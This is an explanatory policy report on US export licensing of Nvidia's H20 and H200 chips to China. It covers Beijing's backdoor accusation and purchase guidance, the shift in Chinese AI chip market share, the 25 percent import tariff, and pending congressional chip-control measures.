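The day after the summons, a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" demanded "convincing security proofs" from the company, according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. According to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, an editor at *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, had posted it in a chatty style on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. It never appeared in print, though media around the world attributed it to the newspaper. The China Media Project saw it as an attempt to intimidate Nvidia, not as a formal statement of the leadership's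 views. On August 10, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV added that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, and that consumers could choose not to buy it (The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*).

Press reports on August 12 disagreed about how far regulators had gone. Sources told Reuters that the CAC and other agencies had asked companies including Tencent and ByteDance why they needed H20s when they could buy Chinese chips, but had not ordered them to stop (Deccan Chronicle's *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*). *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips* (Wu and Olcott, 2025) reports that the industry ministry was asking similar questions. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) describes notices discouraging use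 of the chip, especially for government or national security work. The Information reported that the CAC had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend all purchases of Nvidia chips.

A later *Financial Times* account, summarized in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, falls between these versions. In that account, the CAC informally notified companies to place no new H20 orders until the government had finished a national security review. All of these reports could be accurate if agencies gave different instructions or became stricter over several weeks. In early September, however, Reuters again reported that companies had received no order to stop. The difference between informal advice and an order may not have mattered much in practice, because a company that ignored the CAC's advice risked a large fine.

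The September order concerned the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that can also run AI models. Nvidia had introduced it for China in July. *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips* (Wu, Leng and Bradshaw, 2025) reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to end their testing and orders. Bloomberg confirmed this through its own sources in *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

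It is less clear whether the September order also covered the H20. Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) notes that the *Financial Times* first reported that the order applied to "all" Nvidia AI chips, then removed that word. In October the *Financial Times* again wrote that regulators had told companies to end orders for all Nvidia products.

The Financial Times' October article, *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*, also described the checks at ports. Customs officers had previously done little to stop chip imports as long as importers paid the duties. They now looked for H20s and RTX Pro 6000Ds, and one person said they had recently extended the checks to all advanced chips, including smuggled ones. Some officials also examined companies' past import declarations. IFP's description of the measures as an import ban may therefore be accurate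 in effect, but Beijing never announced a ban.

The antitrust case concerned Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox, a networking equipment maker, and had no direct connection with the H20. China had approved the purchase in 2020 with conditions. After a preliminary investigation, the market regulator decided that Nvidia had violated those conditions and the antimonopoly law, and it announced a further investigation (CGTN's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025)). The regulator gave its finding in a single sentence, according to Chan's *China says Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, according to a preliminary investigation* (2025), and did not impose a penalty.

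### The backdoor accusation

The CAC was concerned about location checks, which reveal where a chip is, and remote shutdown functions, or kill switches, which let someone other than the owner disable it.

One proposed kind of location check works by timing messages. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance:

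maximum distance = (round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond) ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 45 milliseconds. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer.

American supporters of location checks mainly wanted to catch smuggled chips. Finding an H20 in Beijing would not reveal smuggling if the chip was licensed for use there, but the Chinese government might still object to the US government knowing which data centers had the chips.

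A kill switch would require circuitry or software that shuts the chip down on an outside command, and a network connection or software update to deliver that command. A chip could also shut itself down unless it regularly received authorization to keep running. A location check does neither, so evidence that a chip has a location check would not show that it has a kill switch, or vice versa.

In its statement, the CAC cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking. CGTN's *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025) mentions a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May to require location verification for export-controlled chips. It also reports that Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, said tracking technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. About a week before the summons, the Trump administration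 had published an AI Action Plan that recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features".

These proposals gave Beijing a reason to ask questions, but they are not evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. Cotton's bill was not law, and under the Action Plan, agencies were only to look into the idea. The CAC also claimed that American experts, whom it did not name, had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies as mature. It cited no vulnerable component, test result or security incident, and it does not appear to have published technical evidence since then.

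Nvidia denied the accusation immediately, and at greater length in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company distinguished hidden controls from optional software that customers know about and agree to use, such as tools for monitoring a chip's performance. It compared a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia also used the post to oppose American proposals to require such controls, so it was addressing Washington as well as Beijing.

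Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in denying the CAC's accusation. The company also could not fully prove its denial, because it is very difficult to show that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains no hidden function. But the CAC, which made the accusation, gave the public no evidence to test.

Chinese officials also worried that the material Nvidia asked its customers to submit for US government review might include sensitive information such as client data, one source told Reuters. This concern had a firmer basis, since the US licensing process could create the risk even if the chip itself was secure.

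### Which motive fits the timing and the targets?

The security explanation fits part of the guidance. Regulators discouraged the H20 most strongly for government and national security work, where a backdoor would do the most harm. China's security ministry had also published a general warning about backdoors in foreign chips on July 21, ten days before the summons.

But officials also asked private internet companies why they weren't buying Chinese chips, a question about industrial policy. The reported guidance concerned new purchases, even though Chinese companies probably already had more than a million H20s. If regulators believed that Washington could disable the chip, the H20s already in use were the more urgent problem. A cautious government might still start with new orders, because replacing working chips is expensive.

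According to the *Financial Times*, Chinese officials found Lutnick's comments about selling China America's fourth-best chip "insulting" and looked for ways to discourage purchases. The timing of the summons, 16 days after Lutnick spoke, fits this account, but his comments cannot explain the earlier guidance of September 2024 or March 2025. Lutnick had also described the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and a government that wanted self-sufficiency would have opposed that plan even if he had put it politely.

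Some evidence suggests that Beijing wanted leverage in trade negotiations. *For Nvidia* (Chen) reports that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm. The market regulator announced its antitrust finding while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid, and had reportedly reached it weeks earlier but delayed the announcement (Duong (2025), *China accuses NVIDIA of violating anti-monopoly laws*). An antitrust case is useful for bargaining because the government can publicly threaten a penalty and later drop the case.

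Discouraging H20 purchases could also have put pressure on Washington, since the Trump administration wanted Nvidia to make the sales. Trump had suggested on August 11 that he might allow a better chip, but Beijing responded by extending its restrictions to another chip and increasing border checks. It was also helping its companies switch to Chinese chips, which it would have had less reason to do if it mainly wanted concessions.

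Beijing's wish to protect domestic chipmakers explains more of the evidence. Before the order on the RTX Pro 6000D, regulators asked Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu to report how their own chips compared with the ones Nvidia could sell in China. One person told the *Financial Times* that the regulators had concluded the Chinese chips were comparable or better. An industry insider said that senior officials now expected domestic supply to be sufficient.

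Electricity policy also favored Chinese chips. By November 2025, local governments were cutting energy bills by up to half for some large data centers that used them, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025). Local governments subsidized these chips because they were Chinese, even though they use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work and the NDRC and the CCTV-linked account had both objected to the H20 on environmental grounds.

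This explanation fits AMD's sales less well. AMD sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025, while Nvidia's H20 sales were close to zero. Bloomberg reported that the August guidance also affected AMD, but it was unclear whether any notice named the MI308. If Beijing had wanted only to protect Huawei, it should have objected to both chips. Perhaps AMD's sales were too small to matter, at less than 3 percent of the value of the H20 orders in early 2025. AMD's chips also don't run CUDA, the Nvidia software that made it hard for Huawei to win over developers. Or Beijing may have singled out Nvidia partly for political reasons, in which case the resentment over Lutnick's remarks mattered more than the earlier guidance suggests.

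### Could China do without the H20?

Judged by hardware specifications alone, the regulators' view of Chinese chips was reasonable. Huawei's engineers say the Ascend 910C performs about 750 trillion 16-bit operations per second, five times the H20's 148 trillion, though it reads its memory about 20 percent more slowly. But engineers at Chinese technology companies told Reuters that Nvidia's chips still performed better, and Nvidia's software remained easier to use.

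Quantity was the bigger problem. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors in China, could not buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, because of US-led export controls. It had to use older equipment, and reportedly only 20 to 40 percent of its Ascend dies were fully functional. Each 910C needs two good ones:

At 20 percent: 2 ÷ 0.20 = 10 dies made for each 910C

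At 40 percent: 2 ÷ 0.40 = 5 dies made for each 910C

Some chips also fail during assembly, so the real numbers would be higher.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers and placed next to the processor. Washington banned exports of this memory to China in December 2024, so Chinese chipmakers had to use stockpiles or rely on domestic memory companies, which were behind South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Every H20 came with 96 gigabytes of the memory attached. By discouraging purchases, Beijing gave up a legal source of a component its chipmakers were short of.

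In September 2025, four people involved in procurement told Reuters that Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies still wanted Nvidia chips because Huawei and Cambricon could not supply enough (BNN Bloomberg, *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy*, 2025). Two of them said the companies wanted assurance that Nvidia was processing their H20 orders. The companies were also watching Nvidia's plans for the B30A, a chip from its newer Blackwell generation that Washington had not yet approved for China. They expected it to cost about twice as much as the H20, and one source said it could be up to six times as powerful. At six times the power, each unit of computing power would cost about a third as much as on the H20.

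The H20s that companies had stockpiled before April made it easier for Beijing to discourage new purchases. Tencent said in August that it had enough chips and did not plan to buy H20s, according to ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025). Tencent had good reason to say this in public because regulators had just questioned it, but the claim is more plausible because it had been one of the largest buyers earlier in the year.

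By 2026 Chinese suppliers had gained a much larger share of the country's AI chip market. The investment research firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 percent of that market in 2025, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The market research firm IDC put Nvidia's share at 34 percent and Huawei's at 28 percent in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

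| | Nvidia | Huawei | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Bernstein estimate | About 40% | About 40% | About 20% |
| First half of 2026, IDC shipments | 34% | 28% | 38% |
| All of 2026, Bernstein forecast | About 8% | About 50% | About 42% |

In the IDC figures, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 percent of shipments, Cambricon 5 percent, Baidu's affiliate Kunlunxin 4 percent and Hygon 3 percent. With Huawei, the four had 47 percent. Smaller Chinese suppliers would probably bring the total above half, which agrees with *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two companies were set to dominate the market for AI servers.

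Bernstein and IDC are probably measuring different things. If Nvidia had 34 percent of the market in the first half of 2026 and sold nothing in the second, its full-year share would fall to 8 percent only if the market more than tripled between the two halves. IDC counts chips, while Bernstein may measure revenue or exclude some products that IDC includes.

IDC's figure for Nvidia is also surprisingly high. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in six months, while Nvidia was excluding data-center chips for China from its revenue forecasts. The total may include H200s, less powerful chips or chips that arrived through other countries.

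The shipment numbers still give a rough idea of how much of the gap Huawei filled. Nvidia's shipments were 44 percent lower than a year earlier:

Nvidia, first half of 2025: 678,000 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.21 million

Nvidia's decrease: 1.21 million − 678,000 ≈ 530,000

Huawei's increase: 572,000 − just over 300,000 ≈ 270,000 at most

Huawei therefore made up about half of Nvidia's lost chip shipments. Other Chinese companies made up some of the rest, since nine of the 11 that IDC tracks increased their shipments. Shipment counts don't show whether China's total computing power grew more slowly, because chips vary too much in performance. But in June 2026, Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply.

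China could manage without the H20, but its AI companies had fewer chips than they wanted. Government offices, which regulators were most concerned about, probably gave up little. Nvidia said in August that China had "ample supply of domestic chips" and had never relied on American ones for government operations. The shortage mainly hurt companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, which had to serve AI models to very large numbers of users.

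### Testing two American predictions

Opponents of the April restriction, including Jensen Huang, predicted that cutting off H20 sales would speed up the development of China's chip industry. Lutnick and David Sacks predicted that selling the chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

Huawei's growth since April 2025 seems to support the first prediction. Its shipments nearly doubled in a year, according to IDC. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese chipmakers aimed to triple the country's output of AI processors in 2026.

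However, Huawei had shipped more than 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025, when the restriction had been in force for less than three months. Before it lost the H20 as a competitor, it had already planned to make 400,000 Ascend chips that year. Chip factories take years to build, so much of the production in early 2026 must have depended on earlier investment or on dies Huawei had already stockpiled. Since supply was already the main limit on Chinese chips, extra demand could not immediately increase production. It could give Huawei more revenue and confidence to invest, but most of that effect would come later.

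The second prediction was never properly tested, because sales did not resume on a significant scale. The best evidence comes from the period before April 2025, when the H20 needed no license and Beijing's discouragement was mild. Chinese companies bought the chip in large numbers, consistent with Lutnick's argument, but Huawei's business grew at the same time. Those sales did not stop China from developing alternatives, though they may have slowed the switch to them.

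Chinese companies also remained partly dependent on Nvidia after H20 sales collapsed. Li reported in July 2026 that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models in China, even though domestic chips had more than half of the market. Chinese companies had gone further in replacing Nvidia for the work the H20 did best.

Lutnick and Sacks also wrongly assumed that the Chinese government would let companies keep buying whatever was most useful to them. Even if individual companies would have stayed with Nvidia, the plan could not work once regulators told them not to.

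The effects of the American and Chinese policies are hard to separate. From April to July 2025, Washington blocked H20 sales while earlier Chinese guidance was still in place. From August, Washington issued licenses but could stop at any time, and Beijing pressed companies not to use them. In both periods, buyers had reason to doubt that Nvidia could keep supplying them. A rise in Huawei's sales could be due to the April restriction, Beijing's guidance, better Huawei chips or the growth of AI.

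One executive's comment suggests that Beijing's actions changed companies' plans more than Washington's did. The executive, who works at a Chinese technology company, told the *Financial Times* in September that people had hoped Nvidia's supply would return if politics improved. "Now it's all hands on deck to build the domestic system," the executive said. This is a single anonymous account, but it fits the Reuters report from two weeks earlier that large buyers were still asking about their H20 orders.

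AMD faced the same American conditions as Nvidia and still made substantial sales, so those conditions alone did not make sales impossible. The comparison is imperfect because AMD started from a much smaller business in China and sold a different product.

### The effect on Nvidia

Nvidia had prepared for a much larger recovery in sales than it got. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the company had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock and had asked TSMC to make more. In September, Reuters' sources put the price at $10,000 to $12,000 per chip, which would make that stock worth $6 billion to $8.4 billion. Nvidia sold roughly $60 million of H20s under the licenses, at most about 1 percent of that value.

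In late August, The Information reported that Nvidia had told some suppliers to stop work on the H20. Huang was reportedly still telling suppliers that demand was strong. Both accounts could be true if Chinese companies wanted the chip but Nvidia doubted that regulators would let them buy it. Nvidia also had so many chips in stock that it had little reason to make more until orders arrived.

In November, Colette Kress told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" that quarter, and blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. Beijing's guidance was probably the largest factor, but the American demand for payment also delayed shipments. Reuters reported that Nvidia had not begun shipping under its licenses by late August because it was still resolving issues with the revenue-sharing deal. Nvidia therefore missed several weeks in which some companies might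 still have accepted deliveries.

Investors reacted mildly to the loss. Nvidia's shares were down 3 percent on the afternoon that news of the RTX Pro 6000D order broke, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025). Huang told reporters in London that day that he was "disappointed" but that China and the United States had "larger agendas to work out". In 2026 he told the Associated Press that US export controls had shut Nvidia out of China. His explanation fits the longer decline, but when H20 sales collapsed in the second half of 2025, Washington was issuing licenses and Beijing was telling companies not to buy.

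## Did charging for chip licenses outlast the H20?

The charge outlasted the H20 and grew. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, in return for a 25 percent payment to the US government. His administration put this into effect in January 2026 through a licensing rule and an import tariff. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter, 40 times its total under the H20 licenses, and then stopped shipping them. In early December 2026 the rule was still in place but Nvidia was no longer using it, and congressional leaders had agreed to add new limits on chip sales to the annual defense bill.

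### From the H20 to the H200

Trump announced the decision on December 8, weeks after meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in South Korea. Trump said he and Xi had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

The announcement left the form of the payment unclear. The Congressional Research Service describes it as 25 percent "of an unspecified sum of money". Trump called it a tariff, while the law firm Covington (2026) calls it revenue sharing. After the announcement, the White House said the chips would go through a "security review" in the United States on their way from Taiwan, and the government would collect the money when they arrived.

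The table compares the manufacturers' specifications for the chips with the limits BIS set in January. The MI325X is an AMD chip that the same rule covers.

| | H20 | H200 | MI325X | January 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | 15,824 | about 20,900 | below 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 4,000 | 4,800 | 6,000 | below 6,500 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 96 | 141 | 256 | none |

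The H200 has the same computing power as an H100, 6.7 times that of an H20, and more and faster memory than either. It therefore doesn't share the H20's weakness in training and in serving many users. With the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example, an H200 could generate about 69 tokens per second for one user, compared with 57 on an H20. For a few hundred users, it could generate about 14,100 per second in total, compared with 2,100.

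The administration could not defend this sale with the arguments it had used for the H20. In July 2025, Howard Lutnick had played down the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Five months later, Trump approved the H200, which the Congressional Research Service calls Nvidia's second-best. Scott Bessent had argued that Huawei already had an equivalent to the H20. The H20 had much less computing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, but the H200 is about a third faster than the 910C at 16-bit calculations and reads its memory about 50 percent faster.

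But the H200 is aging. By November 2026 Nvidia was shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### What the January rule requires

BIS issued its rule on January 13, 2026, and it took effect two days later. Until then, the agency had applied a presumption of denial to any application to export an H200 to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip is below both limits in the table and the exporter meets a list of conditions.

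Unlike the October 2023 thresholds, the new rule limits memory bandwidth, but the limit is more than 60 percent above the H20's bandwidth. BIS seems to have set the limits to fit the MI325X, which comes within 1 percent of the maximum for computing power. The H200 is about a quarter below both limits.

The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States. BIS still presumes denial if Nvidia ships the same chip straight from Taiwan to China, so Nvidia has to bring every H200 into the United States first to get the easier review. The testing requirement alone would not make this necessary, because an exporter may send the laboratory a representative sample. This supports a view, which the Congressional Research Service found in press coverage, that the detour exists mainly so the government can collect its 25 percent.

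Several conditions that Covington lists address critics' earlier objections to H20 sales. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American customers' orders. Exports also must not use factory capacity needed to make similar or better chips for American customers, a concern the experts raised in their July 2025 letter to Lutnick.

The rule also limits volume. The chips exported under a license may have no more than half the total computing power of the identical chips that the exporter has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Since the chips are identical, this is simply a limit on their number:

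H200s shipped for use in the United States: 1,000,000 (an invented figure)

Most that Nvidia could export under the license: 1,000,000 × 0.5 = 500,000

This limit is loose for a popular chip because the American total includes every unit sold since the chip went on sale, so it keeps rising. Covington's description also refers to exports under "the license", so it is unclear whether several licenses for the same chip share one limit.

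The remaining conditions concern who uses the chips and how. The exporter must affirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and that no military user or blacklisted company will get remote access to them. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must describe the buyer's physical security. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must name any intended customers from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

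A buyer that rents out computing power also may not transfer a model's weights to anyone the license does not cover. Read literally, this condition would be awkward for Alibaba, a large cloud provider that has published many of its models for anyone to download.

These conditions are much more detailed than anything the government published about the H20. But BIS has to rely largely on statements from exporters, who rely on their Chinese customers. Moolenaar's complaint about DeepSeek still applies, because Nvidia may not know where a customer's work will end up.

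### The charge on one chip

A licensed H200 is meant to reach China in these steps:

1. Nvidia applies to BIS for a license and certifies that it meets the conditions.
2. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and Nvidia ships it to the United States.
3. The US government collects a tariff of 25 percent of the chip's value when it enters the country.
4. An independent American laboratory tests the chip, or a sample from the same shipment.
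5. Nvidia exports the chip to the approved buyer, and Chinese customs officers decide whether to let it in.

Suppose an H200 enters the United States with a declared value of $30,000, a round number chosen for illustration:

H200: 0.25 × $30,000 = $7,500

H20, at IFP's assumed price: 0.15 × $12,000 = $1,800

The government would collect more than four times as much on an H200 as it had expected on an H20. This matches critics' warning in 2025 that the government would earn the most from exports of the most powerful chips.

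If Nvidia sold the chip for the same $30,000, it would keep $22,500 after the 25 percent tariff, before production costs. To keep $30,000, it would need to charge $40,000, a price increase of one third, compared with nearly 18 percent for the H20 payment.

The tariff is based on the chip's value at import, while the H20 payment was to be a share of revenue from China, so the two amounts may differ. If Nvidia declared a chip's value as $20,000 at the border and then sold it to a Chinese customer for $30,000, the 25 percent tariff would be $5,000, or about 17 percent of the sale price. Customs rules limit how low a company can set the declared value, but the tariff could still cost Nvidia less than 25 percent of its sales.

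The tariff also changes who loses money if Beijing refuses a shipment. Under the H20 arrangement, the US government would have received nothing without a sale. The government collects the tariff in step 3, before the chip reaches Chinese customs, so Nvidia could pay the tariff on a chip it cannot deliver.

### Ten approved buyers and a closed border

The US government granted a first license, for a small number of H200s, in February 2026. It eventually approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

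Around the time BIS issued its rule, the Chinese government reportedly told companies that it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as for universities and other research institutions. Covington warned its clients that Chinese regulators might block many of the exports that BIS licensed.

Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, disclosed in mid-July that H200 deliveries to China had begun but were very limited. Licensed H200s can therefore have made up only a small part of the 678,000 Nvidia chips that IDC counted in China in the first half of 2026.

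Beijing then let in a limited number of H200s. In November, Reuters reported that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months, and that around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports.

Trump and Xi met again in September 2026. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, pressing Trump on export controls as the meeting began. The meeting did not open China to the H200, since Beijing was still holding up the chips in Hong Kong two months later.

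Beijing's motive was probably the same as with the H20. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said Beijing would rather build demand for China's own chip industry, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Regulators may have allowed some exceptions because the H200 has much more computing power, but they did not abandon the policy.

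### The $2.4 billion quarter, and the halt

On November 17, 2026, Colette Kress said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25 but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Nvidia's August forecast had assumed no licensed sales to China. Those sales made up only about 2.2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported. H20 sales had made up about 10 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter when Washington restricted the chip.

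At the illustrative price of $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. This fits the report that several companies received about 10,000 each. The actual number could be lower, because the H20 is also a Hopper chip and Kress did not give separate figures for the two.

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are harder to explain because, at the same price, they would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia reported selling. Nvidia may still have owned them and so not yet counted them as sales, or the anonymous sources may have overestimated the number.

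There is no widely reported figure for how much the tariff has raised. If all of the $2.4 billion came from H200s, and their declared value equaled their sale price, the government would have collected:

0.25 × $2.4 billion = $600 million

That is probably close to the maximum for those sales, since Nvidia may have declared lower values or included some H20s. But the government may also have collected money on chips that Nvidia has not sold. If 600,000 H200s entered the United States at $30,000 each before going to Hong Kong, the tariff on them would have come to $4.5 billion.

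Several events could explain the halt. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the previous week, and Kress was temporarily in charge. Technopolis attributes Huang's departure partly to his relationship with the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. On the day Kress spoke, Nvidia also announced a new board committee to oversee national security and export controls. According to Caixin, the new management was more cautious about China.

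The day before, the US government had issued rules that bar foreign data centers from using advanced American chips to serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies estimated they could reduce Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. At their autumn pace, licensed sales to China would have brought in less than $10 billion a year. By these figures, Chinese customers' use of chips abroad was worth several times more to Nvidia than the sales Huang had spent years defending. The government collected no H200 tariff on the chips used abroad.

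Beijing's policy is enough to explain why Nvidia gave up the Chinese sales, since a company with hundreds of thousands of chips stuck in Hong Kong had little reason to send more. Technopolis concludes that Nvidia wanted to avoid further trouble with Washington, which is also possible. Nvidia reinstated Huang later in November, but his return did not immediately end the halt. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) still described the H200 sales as stopped on December 4.

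### How the two arrangements compare

| | H20 and MI308 | H200 and similar chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 15 percent of revenue from licensed sales to China | 25 percent of value at import |
| Legal form | An "expectation" that officials expressed | A tariff under Section 232, set by Proclamation 11,002 |
| Published rules | None for the payment or the licenses | A tariff proclamation and a BIS licensing rule |
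| When payment is due | Never specified | When the chips enter the United States |
| Licensed sales | About $60 million of H20s in total; about $390 million of MI308s in the last quarter of 2025 | At most $2.4 billion by Nvidia in the quarter ending October 25, 2026 |
| Money for the government | No known payment; $9 million and $58.5 million at the 15 percent rate | No published total found in company or press reports; up to about $600 million on those sales |

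The change of legal form mattered most for collecting the money. Nvidia could wait for a regulation before paying its share of H20 revenue, but an importer has to pay a tariff to bring goods into the country. The second arrangement has probably raised hundreds of millions of dollars, while the first may have raised nothing. (The tariff's legality is still disputed.)

Publishing rules did much less to increase sales. Buyers and sellers knew what Washington required for the H200, but Beijing still decided how many chips could enter China. The $2.4 billion was about half of what Nvidia earned from the H20 in the quarter when Washington restricted it, even though the H200 is a better and more expensive chip.

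The 25 percent tariff also did not formally replace the 15 percent payment. After the tariff took effect, AMD still described the payment as an expectation in its February 2026 filing.

### Congress's answer

Of the main proposals in Congress, H.R. 6875 would give lawmakers the most direct control. Under the bill, BIS could not issue a license for covered chips until Congress passed a joint resolution approving the sale, so Congress could block a license by doing nothing. If each of the ten approved H200 buyers had needed a separate license, Congress might have had to pass ten resolutions. The bill has not become law.

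The AI OVERWATCH Act, which takes a different approach, has come closer to passing. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, according to *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (WBIW, 2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers were adding three export-control measures to the bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

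Faisal describes the three measures as they stood in December:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
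- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls.

The 30-day window is a much weaker check than H.R. 6875, because a license would go ahead if Congress did nothing. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress would probably need two-thirds of both chambers to stop an H200 license that the president supported. The ban on Blackwell chips would be firmer, since it would not require a new vote for each sale.

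The tracking requirement could also make Beijing less willing to admit American chips. China's internet regulator cited proposals for tracking when it questioned the H20's security, and under the Chip Security Act it could cite a legal requirement instead.

In 2025 Nvidia had defeated an earlier measure, the GAIN AI Act, by lobbying with the White House's support to remove it from that year's defense bill. The act would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. The supply conditions in BIS's January rule partly serve the same aim.

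The company had less success in 2026. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal wrote that Scott's approval was the last one congressional leaders needed to include the measures in the defense bill. Huang testified before Scott's committee the same day and acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to lobby against his bill and asked why Huang now supported it.

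Faisal expected Congress to release the final defense package within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures have a good chance of becoming law, but both chambers still have to vote on the package and the president has to sign it.

If the package passes as Faisal describes it, BIS could still license the H200 and the government could still collect its 25 percent charge for access to China. The package's three measures do not include the bill that Krishnamoorthi and Kamlager-Dove introduced in November 2025 to prohibit such charges.
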